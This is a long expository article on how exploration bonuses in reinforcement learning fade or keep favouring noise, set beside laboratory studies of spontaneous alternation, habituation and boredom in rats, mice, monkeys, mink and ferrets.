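Caron and colleagues' proof that information-gain bonuses fade to zero assumes that each outcome follows a fixed rule plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and that the agent's starting beliefs do not rule out the truth. Under further assumptions, they find a rate of decline of:

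n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

Here d is the number of inputs to the rule and α measures how smooth the rule is. With two inputs and α = 2, halving this quantity takes 8 times as much data. With ten inputs and α = 1 (a rougher rule), it takes 4,096 times as much. A bonus that is certain to fade may therefore still be large when training ends.

Whether the total information gain has a limit depends on what there is to learn. If the hidden average were one of 16 equally likely values, learning it completely would take 4 bits, and the agent could not expect to gain more by pressing further. Viteri and colleagues show that the total is finite whenever the agent's starting uncertainty has finite entropy. But the average in the example can be any real number, so there is always another digit to learn. The total after N presses is ½ log₂(N+1) bits, which is about 5 bits after a thousand presses and 10 after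 a million. Each further bit requires quadrupling the total number of presses, so the gain from a single press soon becomes negligible, though it never reaches zero.

These results apply to bonuses for information about fixed rules. A bonus for information about the current state of the world may never fade. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. Each throw resolves the uncertainty about which face will come up, so the agent receives a bonus of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, every time, even though it learns nothing new about how dice behave. The same source calls this "camping on a toy".

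Rules can also change. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) studies sources whose hidden average drifts over time. Suppose the average in the box shifts before every press, with a variance of 0.01 per shift. The information gain about the current average then levels off at about 0.072 bits per press, roughly where it was after nine numbers in the original example. If the agent leaves the box alone for a hundred steps, the next number gives about 0.53 bits, slightly more than the first. The information gain recovers for the same reason as in Agrawal and colleagues' maze with moving rewards, and it should recover when the world changes.

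Piray also proves that the best possible exploration bonus never decreases as drift increases and never increases as noise increases. Many standard methods explore more when either increases, because both make the agent less certain. The agent usually has to infer whether it is dealing with drift or noise. If it mistakes noise for drift, it explores most where observations are least useful. Even a well-designed bonus can fail to reject noise when the agent's beliefs about the noise are wrong.

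### Learning progress

A learning-progress bonus compares the agent's current prediction error with its earlier one:

bonus = expected error before the last update − error now

Like information gain, it is zero when the average is on the lid. It fades faster at the box, and its total cannot exceed 1 because the agent can remove only that much error.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the logarithm of the error and proves that this kind of bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the errors fully determine how well each possible model fits the data.

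Progress is hard to measure in practice. After 99 numbers, the expected progress at the box is about 0.0001, but the squared error on any one press typically varies by about 1.4, so the noise in a single comparison is about 14,000 times larger than the progress. Hou and colleagues train a separate network to estimate the expected error of the previous model, and they prove that comparing against just one earlier version can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something. Burda and colleagues chose to imitate a random network partly because they thought measures of improvement would take a lot of computation at large scale.

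Learning progress can also be zero because the learner lacks the background, as with the lecture in Hungarian. The learner then gets no bonus for staying, but could learn from the lecture after some preparation.

### A bonus can fade and still favour noise

Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent that maximised its bonus perfectly would end up with the best evidence available. Their main example is a machine whose alarm may go off a single time, at a moment the agent can't foresee, or may stay silent forever. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes:

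- Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display.
- Play keeps the display on without revealing the answer. The display shows digits that the agent can control and colours chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display. An agent that chose inspection could produce an equally good sequence of colours by tossing a coin, but one that chose play can't work out the answer it passed up, because however long the alarm stays silent, it might still ring later.

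Several bonuses favour play anyway. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects receives at most about 16.6 from a pseudo-count bonus, while one that keeps pressing the right button in play mode receives at least 19.5, because the display produces a wider variety of labels. Play also yields a larger bonus over every longer fixed period. Two rewards for improbable observations favour play too, whatever weight the agent gives to the future. Empowerment, a reward for having influence over what one will observe, also favours play, because the agent can change the digits only while the display is on.

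The count bonus fades for every label in this example but still leads the agent to the wrong choice. Fading limits how long an agent stays interested in something, but it doesn't ensure that the agent chooses something it can learn from.

Rewards for changes in belief do better. Viteri and colleagues test information gain and three other measures of how far the agent's probabilities move, and all four favour inspection as long as the agent values earlier rewards more than later ones. Without that preference, information gain no longer distinguishes the two modes, because both eventually remove, on average, all 2 bits of the agent's initial uncertainty about the alarm.

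In a second example, one action reveals four random bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. With all rewards weighted equally, information gain gives 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for the first and 3 for the second, because it counts the change at each step. A reward based on the square roots of the probabilities also wrongly favours the second action. The Brier reward, which adds up squared changes, correctly favours the first.

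Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent considers each of them possible, information gain and the Brier reward, added up over time without discounting, increase with every real improvement in the evidence. The undiscounted totals tie in the alarm example because the alarm can ring at infinitely many times.

They also find a problem with compression progress, a relative of learning progress that rewards an agent for finding a shorter way to describe its past observations. In their example, one button reveals a fact about the world and then repeats it forever, and the other reveals the result of a coin toss and repeats that forever. The two records look alike, so a compression program that has no information about which button is informative gives them the same score. Pressing the useless button is therefore among the best choices for at least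 one way of wiring the buttons. All these results apply to agents that maximise their bonus exactly, while trained agents do so only approximately.

### Bonuses as reward shaping

Engineers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning, such as a small payment for moving closer to a goal. This is called reward shaping, and Lidayan and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses are a form of it in which the hints concern what the agent knows as well as where it is. They divide the value of the agent's situation into two parts:

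total value = value of information + value of opportunity

The value of information is how much more reward an ideal agent could expect because of what it has learned so far. The value of opportunity is the reward it could expect from its current position with only its starting beliefs. A bonus helps when it rewards increases in the sum of these two values and misleads when it rewards something else. Watching static produces a high prediction error but adds nothing to the value of information. Even a bonus for information gain can mislead, since an agent might spend its time learning details that will never affect its rewards. Agrawal and colleagues' theory of boredom likewise gives no value to information about situations that will not come up again.

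Their remedy is to pay for changes in a running score instead of paying for each surprising event. The score, φ, is called a potential, and the bonus for each step is:

bonus = γ × φ(after) − φ(before)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. When γ is 1, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total bonus equals the final score minus the initial score. An agent can't increase it by looping through the same states.

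Lidayan and colleagues prove that if the score has an upper limit and never falls, the bonus eventually stops distorting the agent's choices, and any policy that then maximises the combined reward is also close to the best for the original task. In one of their examples, an agent has 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the score is the number of different levers it has tried. With γ at 1, each new lever earns a bonus of 1, and no bonus remains once the agent has tried them all. With γ at 0.9, every action after that point receives the same bonus of −10, which favours none of them.

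The box fits this scheme if the score is minus the agent's uncertainty about the average, −1/(n+1). This score rises from −1 towards 0, and its increases are exactly the learning progress in the table. The running totals of information gain and of the 1/√N count bonus also never fall, but they have no upper limit, so the theorem does not cover them. A prediction-error bonus is further from meeting the requirement, because in front of a noisy television the error goes up and down without settling.

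To convert the prediction-error bonus, Lidayan and colleagues split it into two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the current state is to a fixed model, so the agent gets a bonus for entering an unfamiliar state but not for staying there. The second is the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases, and watching television static can't keep raising it. In a small simulated world, the agent stayed at the television with the original bonus but not with the converted one.

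The theorem guarantees good behaviour only after the score stops rising, and someone still has to choose a score worth improving. Lidayan and colleagues also suggest replacing the test cases occasionally so that exploration does not stagnate. Each replacement gives the agent something new to improve on, so the bonus lasts longer.

### Matching the bonuses to the off-switches

A bonus of zero makes a place neutral rather than unpleasant. If every bonus has faded and the agent has found no task reward, it has no more reason to leave than to stay, whereas a bored person would want to leave. With that limitation, the bonuses provide the three kinds of off-switch as follows.

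| Bonus | Local satiation | Noise rejection | Global satiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Only where the agent can learn to predict | No | Only in a learnable world without randomness |
| Lifelong count | Yes, if the program recognises the state | No, noise fades no faster than anything else | Nearly, in a finite world |
| First visit only | Yes, after one visit | No | Yes, in a finite world |
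| Random network distillation | Yes, for similar observations | Partial, since endless new images can keep paying | In a finite world, though rescaling works against it |
| Episodic | Yes, until the run ends | No | No |
| Information gain about fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a world the agent can get to know |
| Information gain about a changing state | Partial, with recovery if the state drifts slowly | No, a fair die keeps paying | No |
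| Learning progress | Yes | Yes, if the program can measure it accurately | Yes, once the agent stops improving |

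## Laboratory experiments on how animals lose interest

Animals tend to alternate between the arms of a T-shaped maze, which is the simplest evidence that they lose interest in what they have just seen. A rat put back at the start straight after its first run chooses the other arm about 80% of the time (Papini, 1990, *Book Review -- Spontaneous Alternation Behavior*). Psychologists call this spontaneous alternation because the rat gets no reward for switching.

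A rat that chose at random would switch arms half the time. Rats would switch 80% of the time if they avoided the previous arm on 60% of runs and chose at random on the other 40%.

Rats often try a different route even when their first choice led to food. Glickman (1958), in *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal*, describes a 1918 experiment in which Karl Lashley ran 49 hungry rats through a simple maze. On the first run, 25 took the turn that led to food. On the next run, only eight of those 25 took it again, and the other 17 went to the side they hadn't seen. In a later experiment with four routes to food, 43% of the rats used all four, compared with the 9% expected by chance.

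The tendency fades with time, although experimenters have found different rates. Wells (1956), in *Learning Through Stimulus Satiation*, reviews two of the main studies. Heathers found that rats alternated 85.6% of the time with 15 seconds between runs, 65.6% with two minutes, and 50.3%, about chance, with 15 minutes. Zeaman and House forced rats into the same arm several times in a row before giving them a choice. Every rat switched if the choice came immediately, 71% switched after 12 hours, and 51% after 24 hours. They also found that more forced visits produced more switching, so the extra exposure may be why the effect lasted much longer.

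### Tired of the turn or tired of the arm

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that every response produces a temporary state, which he called reactive inhibition. It resembles fatigue but affects only that response, and it grows with the effort involved and fades with time. A rat that has just turned left would be a little tired of turning left, so it would turn right. This explains why rats alternate less after longer delays and more after repeated forced turns.

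Murray Glanzer argued in *Stimulus satiation* (1953) that rats tire of what they perceive rather than what they do. In his theory, satiation with an object grows in proportion to the time an animal spends perceiving it, spreads to similar objects, and makes the animal less likely to make any response to the object. Leckart's *Satiation Learning* (1963) adds that, under this theory, satiation declines while the animal is away from the object.

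An ordinary T-maze can't separate the two theories, because a left turn always leads to the left arm. Montgomery in 1952 and Glanzer in 1953 instead used a maze shaped like a plus sign. A rat first starts from the south, turns left, and enters the west arm. The experimenter then starts it from the north, where a left turn leads east. If the rat is tired of turning left, it will turn right and enter the west arm again. If it is tired of the west arm, it will turn left again and go east.

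Both experimenters found that rats consistently went to the arm they had visited less recently, even though this meant repeating the same turn. Glanzer ran 26 rats for eight days and started them from opposite ends on half of the days. He also kept rats waiting for ten minutes between runs, either in the starting box, at the choice point, or in the arm they had chosen. The rats alternated most after waiting in the chosen arm. Reactive inhibition should have faded equally in all three places, but satiation with the arm should have kept growing only in rats still inside it.

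The evidence about effort was also mostly against Hull. When Solomon tilted the arms of a T-maze by 16 degrees, so that rats had to climb, alternation rose from 74% to 90%. But strapping weights to the rats' backs did not increase alternation, and neither did lengthening the last stretch of a maze by 38 feet. Tilting may have worked by making the arms feel more distinctive. In their own experiment with a plus-shaped maze, Walker and his colleagues at first found that half the rats alternated arms and half alternated turns. When they tilted the arms, the rats alternated arms, as Glanzer's had.

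Walker's group later rotated the maze between runs to test whether rats were avoiding the arm itself, its position in the room, or the turn. The arm mattered most, its position mattered less, and the turn had no detectable effect. Estes and Schoeffler built a maze in which rats had to repeat a turn to reach somewhere new, and every rat did so.

Later experiments complicated Glanzer's satiation theory. Papini reports that two cues account for nearly all alternation by laboratory rats: the odour trail from the previous run and the direction of travel relative to the room. Satiation can explain why rats avoid an odour trail, but it is harder to see how they could become satiated with a direction. Potegal, Day and Abraham, in *Maze orientation, visual and vestibular cues in two-maze spontaneous alternation of rats*, had rats make their first turn in one maze and their second in another. The rats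 still alternated more often than chance, although they had not just visited either arm of the second maze. They alternated equally often when the mazes stood at right angles, so that neither new arm pointed the way they had gone before. In this experiment, the rats seem to have been avoiding the turn itself.

The rats needed an intact sense of balance to alternate, so this result does not support Hull's fatigue explanation. Blinding them made no difference, but cutting the nerves from their balance organs severely reduced alternation for up to a year. The plus-shaped maze therefore shows that the arm a rat last visited usually affects its choice more than the direction it last turned when the two conflict. Rats may still have reasons for switching other than having seen enough of something.

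### Rats that preferred the arm that had changed

Glanzer's theory also had difficulty explaining what counts as new. In 1956, Kivy, Earl and Walker put rats in the stem of a T-maze whose arms were the same colour. Glass doors let the rats see the arms but not enter them. The experimenters then changed the colour of one arm and removed the doors, and the rats tended to enter the changed arm. Satiation easily explains this, because the rats had been looking at one colour and now preferred the other.

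William Dember reversed the arrangement in the same year. His rats first saw one black arm and one white arm through the glass. He then made both arms the same colour and let the rats choose. If the white arm had become black, for example, any satiation with black should have applied equally to both arms. But according to Wells, the rats favoured the arm that had changed, with odds of less than one in a thousand that this was chance. In a later experiment, reported in *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats*, 13 of 15 rats entered the changed arm on the first test.

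Only the changed arm's combination of colour and position was new. The rats must have remembered each arm's colour and noticed that one no longer matched. Glanzer's theory can explain this if the rats were satiated with "black on the right" but not with "black on the left", but satiation then becomes hard to distinguish from a preference for novelty. Glickman had already concluded that there was no clear way to tell Glanzer's explanation from Montgomery's, which was that new things arouse a drive to explore.

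Dember's rats behaved like an artificial agent with a bonus for violated expectations rather than one with a bonus based on a separate count for each colour. A count bonus would produce the same choice only if the program counted each combination of colour and position as a separate state.

Logan (2004), in *Laws of Learning*, lists several replications of the effect but also a failure by Levine, whose rats showed no preference for the changed arm after three minutes of exposure. Dember blamed the long exposure. His explanation is a little puzzling, since more time to look should have made the change easier to notice.

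### How exploration declines and recovers

Alternation tests record only which arm a rat enters, but other experimenters measured how much an animal explored, for example by counting the maze sections it entered or timing how long it spent near an object. Montgomery proposed that exploration declines during continuous exposure, recovers while the animal is away, and declines less in places that do not resemble the first. His experiments supported the last point. Daniel Berlyne expected recovery to be incomplete, with each bout of exploration shorter than the one before until the animal stopped exploring the object. His rats did spend less time on an object the second time they encountered it.

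The results as a whole were less orderly. Glickman sorts the studies available by 1958 into four groups:

- Exploration fell during each session and recovered completely by the next.
- It fell during each session and also from one session to the next.
- It did not fall at all.
- It rose, either during a session or over several.

Montgomery's own maze studies appear in three of the four groups.

Whether the animal has a choice may be part of the explanation. Welker found that rats forced into a new place explored less as the session went on but started the next session at the original level. Rats that could either enter the new place or stay in a familiar enclosure explored it more and more, both within and between sessions. Fear could account for the rise. Glickman notes that fear and curiosity work against each other, and Sheldon (1969) points out that many field studies found animals avoiding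 new things rather than approaching them. An animal that is becoming less afraid can appear to be growing more curious, which would hide its loss of interest.

Some effects of exposure last much longer than the alternation studies suggest. Leckart forced hungry rats into one arm of a T-maze once a day, with a food pellet there each time. Different groups had 0, 2, 6, 12 or 20 such visits. For the next ten days, each rat had one free choice a day, and the food was still only in the familiar arm. Rats with 6, 12 or 20 forced visits nevertheless preferred the other arm. The preference was most persistent after six visits. Leckart attributed the weaker effect of 20 visits to the rats having come to associate the familiar arm more strongly with food.

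A temporary loss of interest can't easily explain this, because most of it should have worn off in the day between visits. Leckart suggests that each bout of satiation made the rats slightly avoid the arm, and that this avoidance became a habit. Wells found something similar in rats that visited one arm twice as often as the other, again once a day. They tended to prefer the less visited arm if the arms looked different, but not if both were black. After one group had come to prefer the left arm, Wells reversed the schedule so that the left became the more visited arm. Over the next 33 days, at least 75% of the rats still went left on every test. Continuing satiation should have sent them to the right, so something else must have sustained the preference. Part of the explanation may be an unidentified cue outside the maze, which Wells suspected was drawing rats to the left.

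### Monkeys at a window

Robert Butler began testing monkeys in 1953, and they lost interest much more slowly. They learned to solve discrimination problems, such as telling two signals apart, when the only reward was a brief look into the laboratory. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance* describes a 1954 version in which monkeys in dim quarters solved puzzles to reach a door that looked into the next room. A toy train was a strong incentive, and a bowl of fruit a weaker one.

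Butler and Harry Harlow found no decline in the monkeys' looking, and a further study by Butler and Alexander found none within or between sessions. But monkeys in a simple activity cage became less active during each session. Glickman suggests that the difference arose because the view kept changing as people came and went in the laboratory, while the cage soon contained nothing new.

That explanation is plausible, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways. A monkey in a dim box had little else to do, so it may have kept looking at even a moderately interesting view. On an opportunity-cost theory, the lack of alternatives could have mattered as much as the view itself. The sessions may also have been too short to show a loss of interest. Glickman expected that animals given the same apparatus every day for a year would lose interest in even the most complex one.

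The window experiment is the closest of these to a noisy TV, but the resemblance is weak. A monkey could not predict exactly what it would see next, but there was plenty to learn about the room, including who worked there and what they usually did. The toy train was probably more predictable than the people. A view can keep changing without being irreducibly random, so the monkeys' persistence is little evidence of whether they would have watched static.

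The maze experiments are no better as tests of noise rejection. A rat that leaves an arm may have learned everything about it, and Dember's rats reacted to a single change, not to a stream of unpredictable ones. A direct test could give monkeys two windows that showed the same short scenes equally often, one in a pattern the monkeys could learn and the other in random order. If the monkeys gave up on the random window while they were still learning the pattern, they would be rejecting noise. If they tired of both windows at the same rate, local satiation would be enough to explain it. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, so they provide very little evidence on whether animals lose interest in irreducible randomness.

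### Memory and the hippocampus

To avoid an arm it has just visited, a rat must keep some trace of the visit. This requires the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Rats and mice with complete damage to the hippocampus typically choose between the arms at random. But they also fail to learn which places contain food, so they may be unable to tell the arms apart.

*The role of habituation in hippocampus-dependent spatial working memory tasks*, by Sanderson and Bannerman, reviews experiments that get around this problem. The experiments used mice that lack GluA1, a component of one type of receptor through which nerve cells communicate. In a maze with six arms, three of which contained food, these mice learned which arms to visit as quickly as normal mice did. When they could re-enter arms they had already emptied, they did so more often than normal mice. They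 could tell the arms apart and remember them from day to day, but a recent visit to an arm did not discourage them from returning to it.

Sanderson and Bannerman's review then describes an experiment that separates brief from lasting habituation. Mice explored two arms of a Y-shaped maze in five two-minute visits while a door closed off the third arm. The experimenters then opened the door. When the visits were one minute apart, normal mice strongly preferred the new arm, but mice without GluA1 did not. When the visits were 24 hours apart, the mice without GluA1 showed the stronger preference. A second experiment showed that the spacing of the visits caused this reversal, not the delay before the test.

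Sanderson and Bannerman conclude that animals lose interest through two processes that can compete, since removing part of a single process should not make it stronger at longer intervals. In the theory they favour, brief habituation occurs because the memory of a recent stimulus is still active and temporarily blocks a full response. Lasting habituation occurs because the surroundings come to remind the animal of what it will find there. An agent with both an episodic and a lifelong exploration bonus has a similar division, though in the mice it results from memory rather than from a designer's choice.

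*The neurobiological basis of spontaneous alternation* (Lalonde, 2002) lists the thalamus, prefrontal cortex, striatum and cerebellum among the regions besides the hippocampus that animals need to explore new stimuli. According to Papini's review, scopolamine, which blocks the transmitter acetylcholine, reduces alternation to chance, while amphetamine makes animals repeat the same movements.

### What a low alternation score means

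Many laboratories now use alternation as a quick test of memory. *In-depth behavioral characterization of a rat model of Schaaf-Yang syndrome*, a study of a genetic disorder, uses it to assess spatial working memory and cognitive flexibility. *Vitamin D and omega-3 fatty acids attenuate MSG-induced neurodegeneration* treats the percentage of alternations as a measure of working memory and assumes that rats have a strong drive to explore. *Smo-Shh Agonist Purmorphamine Prevents Neurobehavioral and Neurochemical Defects* uses a version of the test with chocolate cake in both arms and interprets a low score as a sign of compulsive behaviour.

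The alternation rate alone can't distinguish these interpretations. A rat may return to the same arm because it has forgotten its last visit, because it remembers but has not lost interest, because it can't stop repeating itself, or because it is hungry or frightened. Papini notes that hunger disrupts alternation, and that 16-day-old rats, which normally don't alternate, may do so at adult rates if the maze smells of their home cage. The smell presumably makes them less upset at being away from the nest rather than improving their memory.

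Sanderson and Bannerman object specifically to the term "working memory". In people, the term means holding information in mind and manipulating it, as when someone repeats a list of digits backwards. Rodents often alternate more than 80% of the time from the start of testing, before they could have learned any rule. Passive habituation would be enough to produce this, so a normal score is weak evidence of anything like human working memory.

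A high alternation score is not clear evidence of curiosity either. *Spontaneous alternation behavior in animals*, a review from the 1980s, concludes that animals alternate because they seek a change of stimulus, and calls the behaviour ubiquitous. Papini, however, reports none in bony fish, turtles or domestic chicks. How widespread alternation is depends largely on whether one counts invertebrates that alternate left and right turns. Logan's catalogue reports that woodlice do this more after contact with a predatory spider than after contact with a fly, which suggests that they are escaping rather than exploring. Their movements resemble a rat's but may not involve any loss of interest.

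### Interest that moves around the maze

Rats seem to lose interest in a particular arm of a maze rather than in exploring the maze. Estes and Schoeffler forced rats into one arm ten times in a row, then gave them ten free choices in quick succession. By the third free choice, the rats no longer avoided the overused arm more often than expected by chance, but they still alternated between the two arms about 65% of the time for the rest of the test. This shows local satiation with recovery and no sign of global satiation. However, ten choices is a short test, and the experimenter kept putting the rats back at the start. A rat left in the maze for days might eventually ignore both arms.

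The rats' choices don't show whether they found the old arm unpleasant. In Montgomery's account, a drive to explore attracts the rat to what is new, so it could leave an arm that it liked. In Leckart's account, the rat avoids what is familiar. This is closer to boredom, and it fits the rats that passed up food. But those rats always had a less familiar arm to go to, so attraction to that arm could also explain their choices. Separating the two explanations requires animals that have nowhere new to go, as is normal for many animals in cages.

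## Boredom in captive animals

A caged animal with nothing new to explore might become hard to interest in anything, or it might investigate whatever turns up. In either case, it may spend much of the day lying still. In the 1980s, the ethologist David Wood-Gush suggested in one paper that piglets in bare pens were bored, and in another that the same piglets were apathetic. He based both interpretations largely on the piglets' inactivity.

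Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, describe this confusion and propose a test to resolve it. An experimenter presents a range of stimuli, from pleasant to unpleasant, to animals from bare cages and to similar animals that have more to do. The possible states predict different reactions in the animals from bare cages:

- Bored animals should show more interest in everything, including things that animals normally avoid.
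- Apathetic animals should show less interest in everything.
- Animals with anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure that is a core symptom of depression, should show less interest in rewarding things but normal interest in unpleasant ones.

The unpleasant stimuli are essential to the test because stress can make the brain's reward system more sensitive. An animal from a bare cage might therefore want treats more than usual without being bored, but greater sensitivity to reward would not explain an interest in the smell of a predator.

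### Mink in bare and enriched cages

Meagher and Mason tested 29 farmed mink, each about ten months old. Sixteen lived in plain wire-mesh cages measuring 75 by 60 cm, each with a nest box. The other 13 had the same cage plus a tunnel to a second one twice as wide, with running water to wade in, shelves, and objects such as rubber dog toys. The experimenters added new objects every month. The mink had lived this way for about seven months before the test.

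Over eight days, the experimenters presented ten stimuli for five minutes each:

- **Rewarding:** a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase, and the faeces of a female (for males only).
- **Neutral or ambiguous:** a plastic bottle, a maraca, a peppermint scent and a scented candle.
- **Unpleasant:** puffs of air, a glove that staff used for handling the mink, bobcat urine, and the silhouette of an eagle moving above the cage.

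They measured how long each mink took to touch the stimulus, how long it stayed in contact, and how long it faced the stimulus. The eagle was out of reach, so for that stimulus they measured only how long the mink faced it. Average times to touch ranged from 1.5 seconds for the toothbrush to 89 seconds for the glove.

Mink from plain cages touched all three types of stimulus sooner than mink from enriched cages, a difference that chance alone would produce about three times in a thousand. They also tended to face and touch every type for longer, but this difference was statistically clear only for the neutral stimuli. When Meagher and Mason analysed the ten stimuli individually instead of by type, the mink from plain cages showed clearly more interest on all three measures.

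This pattern fits boredom and counts against apathy and anhedonia. Fear does not explain it, because the two groups showed signs of fear, such as retreating and screaming, equally often. The stimulus categories were imperfect, since bobcat urine hardly frightened the mink. But the prediction for boredom covers every kind of stimulus, so it depends little on how the experimenters sorted them.

In a separate test, each mink had 15 minutes with 30 pieces of a treat, such as diced hot dog. Mink from plain cages ate a larger share of the treats. They did not eat more of their regular food, so they were probably not just hungrier. The treat result is weaker than the others because it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

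Mink in plain cages also spent more time lying still with their eyes open. The individuals that did this most were quicker to touch rewarding stimuli, but the behaviour was weakly related or unrelated to most other measures, and none of the relationships remained significant after the correction.

### What later studies confirmed

Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2017), in *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*, repeated the experiment with 20 males, including nine pairs of brothers with one brother in each type of cage. Mink from plain cages again spent longer in contact with the stimuli, including the unpleasant ones, but they did not touch the stimuli sooner or eat more treats. Most of the males had just had ten days of regular access to females, which may have relieved boredom in both groups.

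Both experiments compared mink that had been housed differently since they were young, so bare cages might have made the animals permanently inquisitive rather than temporarily bored. Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021), in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, tested this with 30 males that had spent seven months in cages containing only a ball and a shelf. They moved half of them to larger, enriched cages. When they retested the mink, typically six days later, those in the enriched cages spent less time touching the stimuli and tended to spend less time facing them. Their approach times and appetite for treats had not changed. A change within days suggests that the mink's interest in the stimuli reflected a temporary state, as would be expected of boredom.

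When Polanco and colleagues pooled the data from all 79 mink in the three studies, they found that enriched housing consistently reduced the time mink spent touching and facing the stimuli. Lying awake was not related to interest in the stimuli, and it had increased in the mink that moved to better cages, so it is not a reliable sign of boredom.

These results count against global satiation in bare cages, because mink with almost nothing left to learn there kept their general urge to explore. An ordinary count bonus would not produce this behaviour, since an agent's bonus for an air puff depends on how many air puffs it has had, not on how monotonous its other recent experience has been. A novelty bonus that generalises could produce some of it. The enriched mink had seen many new objects, so a plastic bottle may have been less novel to them. That explanation works less well for air puffs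 and predator smells, which are not much like enrichment objects such as dog toys.

Evidence from other species is more limited. In *Does 'playtime' reduce stimulus-seeking and other boredom-like behaviour in laboratory ferrets?*, Burn, Raffle and Bizley (2020) gave 14 female ferrets extra time to play outside their cages. Although the ferrets already lived in groups in enriched, multi-level cages, they spent less time touching unpleasant and neutral stimuli after playtime than under control conditions. Playtime made no difference to their contact with pleasant stimuli. The observer could tell which condition the ferrets were in, so the observer's expectations may have affected the measurements.

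The test can also provide evidence against boredom. Meagher and colleagues cite research on horses in which standing awake and inactive was associated with reduced responses to stimuli, which is closer to depression or apathy. Bare housing may therefore bore some animals and make others unresponsive, depending on the species, the individual or how long they are kept in it.

Before using the test on a new species, researchers have to find out what the animals like and dislike, because approaching a supposedly unpleasant object does not indicate boredom if the animals generally like it. In *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs*, Hintze, Heigl and Winckler (2024) presented 39 pigs with twelve stimuli and had to reclassify five of the stimuli after seeing how the pigs reacted.

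### Mice that gave themselves air puffs

*Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice* (Yawata, Shikano and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on whether mice with nothing to do would deliver something unpleasant to themselves, as some people do with electric shocks. A male mouse spent 15 minutes at a time in a 30 by 20 cm chamber, where it received a brief puff of air in the face each time it poked its nose into a hole in the wall. The chamber contained toys, including a ladder and a seesaw, in some sessions and was empty in others. Each mouse had two sessions of each kind a day for at least three days.

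On average, the 23 mice poked the hole 2.1 times as often when the chamber was empty. In a separate test, mice learned to stay out of a dark room where they had received a puff, which confirmed that they normally avoid puffs.

Mice with toys have less time to poke holes, so the experimenters ran two controls. In the first, the hole produced no puff. The ten mice in this control poked it more often overall than mice that received puffs, so the puffs were evidently still a deterrent. The control mice also poked it more in the empty chamber than in the enriched one, so spare time explained part of the original result. But the difference between the chambers was larger when there were puffs, which spare time alone would not explain.

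In the second control, only one of two holes produced a puff. Five mice made a larger share of their pokes at the puff hole when the chamber was empty. This is the most direct evidence that they sought the puffs, though it comes from very few animals. The larger share may also still have been less than half, so the empty chamber may only have made the puffs less off-putting.

The mice poked more often as a session in the empty chamber went on, as expected if boredom was building up. Their rate of poking did not change across the three days. By the end they had little left to learn about the puffs, which reliably followed a poke, so a bonus for information gain would have faded. The puffs still provided stimulation, and the mice could control when it came.

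Seven of 32 mice poked more than 2.4 times a minute, which Yawata and colleagues call an intense state. Six of the seven first did so in the empty chamber, but afterwards they kept poking at high rates even when they had toys. Boredom may have started this behaviour without sustaining it.

### Pacing and other stereotypic behaviour

Stereotypic behaviour is repeated, apparently purposeless movement, such as pacing. Meagher and Mason counted a mink's whole-body or upper-body movement as stereotypic if the mink repeated it at least three times, and recorded repetitive scratching at the cage walls separately. *Bored at home?*, a 2022 review of research on laboratory rats and mice, lists wire-gnawing, circling and back-flipping as examples in mice.

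This behaviour is common in captive animals, but how common depends on their housing. In the 2017 experiment, nine of the ten mink in plain cages showed it, compared with four of the ten in enriched cages. It accounted for 7.0% of observations in the plain cages and 0.9% in the enriched ones.

Bored animals may pace because they have nothing better to do. Pacing might also relieve boredom by providing some stimulation, which is plausible because some autistic people find repetitive movement rewarding. In the first mink study, the animals that paced most showed less interest in some of the stimuli, as they would if pacing had relieved their boredom.

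The later studies did not support this. Meagher and colleagues found no relationship between pacing and interest in the stimuli, and neither did the pooled analysis of 79 mink. Moving mink to enriched cages reduced both pacing and interest, but the mink whose pacing fell most were not the ones whose interest fell most. Boredom could still cause pacing, since a correlation would be hard to detect if pacing then relieved the boredom. But how much an animal paces is not a usable measure of how bored it is.

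Frustration is another possible cause. *Resilience Metrics in Pigs* (Valfré, Buchini and colleagues, 2026) notes that bare pens prevent behaviours pigs are strongly motivated to perform, such as investigating and chewing, and that this can lead to frustration and to behaviour such as bar-biting. A frustrated pig would need something suitable to chew, whereas a bored one should accept almost any change. A new object to chew would help in either case, so an improvement does not show whether the pig was frustrated or bored.

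Some stereotypic behaviour may instead reflect altered brain function. A 2011 study by Jamie Dallaire and colleagues, which Meagher and Mason cite, found that mink with more repetitive movement also showed more recurrent perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier responses when they are no longer appropriate. Enrichment did not reduce perseveration. An animal with this tendency might keep pacing because it has trouble stopping, even if it is no longer bored.

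Early deprivation could contribute to this. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, enrichment seems to work better when it starts early in life than in adulthood. But mink given enrichment only while young, for example from 4 to 15 weeks of age, showed no substantial long-term benefits. The adult mink that Polanco and colleagues moved to better cages paced less afterwards, so current surroundings matter as well as early ones.

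### Which enrichment keeps working

Environmental enrichment means adding things to an animal's surroundings that are relevant to its needs. The 2025 review reports that complex enrichment reduces pacing, fur-chewing and stress hormones in mink. Simple objects can help too. *Benefits of a Ball and Chain* (Meagher, Dallaire and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that began with 2,032 mink on three farms. Half of the mink received two balls and a hanging chain or length of hose, and these animals showed several signs of better welfare or productivity.

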